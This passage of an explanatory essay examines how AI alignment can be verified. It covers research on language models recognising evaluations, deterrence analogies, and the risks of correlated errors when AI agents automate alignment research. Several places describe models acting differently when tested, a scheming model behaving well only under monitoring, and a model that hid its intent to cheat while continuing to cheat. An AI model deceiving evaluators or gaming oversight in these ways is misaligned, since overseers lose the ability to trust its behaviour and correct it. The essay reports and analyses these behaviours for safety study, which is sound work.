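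The climate also behaves the same whether or not anyone is studying it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested whether six openly available AI models internally distinguish tests from ordinary use. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and measured the average difference in its internal activity between the two. They then used this difference to separate ordinary conversations from questions in an honesty test.

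At the best point inside each model, the method ranked a random pair correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from differences in subject matter, because people's ordinary chats don't resemble test questions. In a separate check, at least 93.9% of each model's written answers to the honesty questions contained no suggestion that the question might be a test. The internal signal was almost useless for predicting which answers would mention a test.

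*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that developers typically measure a model's awareness of being tested by having another AI look for it in the model's written reasoning. This method may miss cases where the model recognizes a test but doesn't mention it. Heidari and colleagues recount that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model often mentioned being tested.

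A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In another experiment, on openly available models, similar edits had at most small effects on the answers.

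Researchers may also be able to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They knew what behaviour to look for because they had trained the difference into the model themselves, but an auditor of an ordinary model would not know this.

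A test may still be informative when the model suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that certain high-stakes tasks could make a model suspect a test wherever it encountered them. If it were equally suspicious in real use, its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide to its behaviour there.

### What deterrence adds

Nuclear deterrence seems a closer match to AI alignment than climate science is, because it involves an opponent who reacts. Fearon's argument about crises carries over well. States that expect a firm response tend not to start a crisis, and a scheming model that expects to be caught would tend to behave well. Its good record under close monitoring would show that the monitoring worked, but would be weak evidence of how the model would behave without it.

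Deterrence research offers less help with checking such claims. Scholars classify the same crises differently, and governments keep their own assessments secret. Alignment researchers have better tools. They can rerun a model from the same starting point many times, changing one detail, which historians can't do with the Cuban missile crisis. They can also examine the model's internal activity.

Neither field's timetable would suit AI. The IPCC takes three to four years to produce a report, while new AI models appear within weeks of each other. A reviewer could keep up by maintaining one standing assessment and rechecking only the parts that a new model affects, much as the National Academies recommended for the social cost of carbon. However, a single new ability could undermine several parts at once.

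### When AI does the research

Some developers hope to solve the problem of speed by having AI agents do alignment research. People would first confirm that one generation of agents is not scheming. Those agents would then help assess the next generation, and so on, with people doing less of the work each time. Each round would end with an overall safety assessment, a judgement, based on all the evidence, of how likely the next system is to be dangerously misaligned.

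Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. An assessment can mislead because individual studies contain undetected errors. It can also mislead when every study is correct within its stated uncertainty, if someone combines the studies as though their uncertainties were unrelated.

People make both kinds of mistake too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for expecting them to be harder to catch when AI does the research:

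- Developers train agents to produce work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people miss.
- Agents make mistakes that a human researcher would rarely make, and reviewers may not think to look for them.
- Agents that share training data, methods and internal parameters can share blind spots.
- Agents can produce far more papers, which creates more hidden links between results and leaves reviewers less time for each one.
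- Later work may depend on arguments that no person can follow.

Papers that seemed unrelated can also become unreliable together, without warning. For example, if a new agent learned to influence its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents for tasks that people are bad at judging. One is to train them on similar tasks with known answers and hope the skill carries over, but this is hard to confirm. The other is to split a hard judgement into easier ones, for instance by having two AIs debate it. Existing versions of this method lack a procedure for recombining answers whose errors are correlated.

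### Ten papers, worked through

A rough calculation shows how much the correlation could matter. Suppose an assessor initially assigns a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to the next system being misaligned. Ten papers then report reassuring results, each of which would halve the odds by itself. If the papers are independent, the odds fall by a factor of 1,024.

If the papers are correlated, the formula for correlated evidence gives the number of independent papers they are equivalent to. The formula was designed for averaging estimates, so it is only approximate when applied to odds.

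| Correlation between papers | Independent papers they are worth | Remaining chance of misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 10% |

Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 increases the remaining risk more than 250-fold, even though the individual papers are unchanged. Even a correlation of 0.1, which a reviewer might easily overlook, increases it more than 25-fold.

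At a correlation of 0.5, another hundred papers of the same kind would lower the 7% only to about 6%. One equally strong paper with an unrelated weakness would halve the odds again, lowering the 7% to about 3.4%.

### The case for optimism

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about how well people can check this work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he groups research by how people can judge it. Some projects aim to improve a number, such as a test score. Others resemble ordinary science, where experiments can contradict an interpretation. In what he calls conceptual research, people can only think and argue about the answer, as they do in much of philosophy.

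Carlsmith puts much alignment work in the second group. Audits for hidden objectives belong there, as does a study in which researchers penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat. The model stopped revealing the intention but kept cheating. Such an experiment can disprove a plausible idea within days, whereas a climate scientist may wait decades to score a projection.

He also rejects the claim that experiments are inadequate because nobody can safely test a system with a real chance to seize power. Evidence can support predictions about situations that haven't happened yet. If you know Bob well, you can be confident before you hand him a knife that he won't stab you.

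This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks only the final test counts. But we trust Bob partly because we have seen many people hold knives, and we have no comparable record of AI systems with the power to do great harm. A model might also have reasons to behave well until it has that power. Carlsmith accepts that this kind of deception is a crucial problem and hopes further experiments can help detect it.

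The speed of AI research could help in another way. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a scenario in which 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers run at ten times human speed. In a year, they would do as much work as one person could do in 100,000 years. This would help greatly with running experiments but much less with interpreting the results, because the copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

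### Where the two sides meet

Carlsmith's argument is strongest for questions that experiments on current models can answer, such as whether a monitor catches a known form of cheating. Bowkis and colleagues have the stronger argument about the overall safety assessment, where someone must decide what many such results imply about a different system. Carlsmith largely agrees with them on this, describing a safety case as at least partly conceptual research and warning that a developer who gets one wrong may have no second chance.

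They differ more over how much of this conceptual work people must finish before AI can take over. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that researchers can build an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers without first making major advances that only argument could check. That AI could then help with the harder questions. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that anyone could tell whether its answers to those questions were good. A reviewer can check a flaw that an AI points out much more easily than its report that there are no flaws.

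Both sides propose similar experiments to find out. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields could reproduce them with the AI's help. Specialists already know the answers, so they could score the attempt. Adding deliberate mistakes to the material would test whether the physicists were checking the AI's reasoning or just trusting it. If their success rate fell as the AI became more capable, developers would have a measurable reason to stop giving it more of the research.
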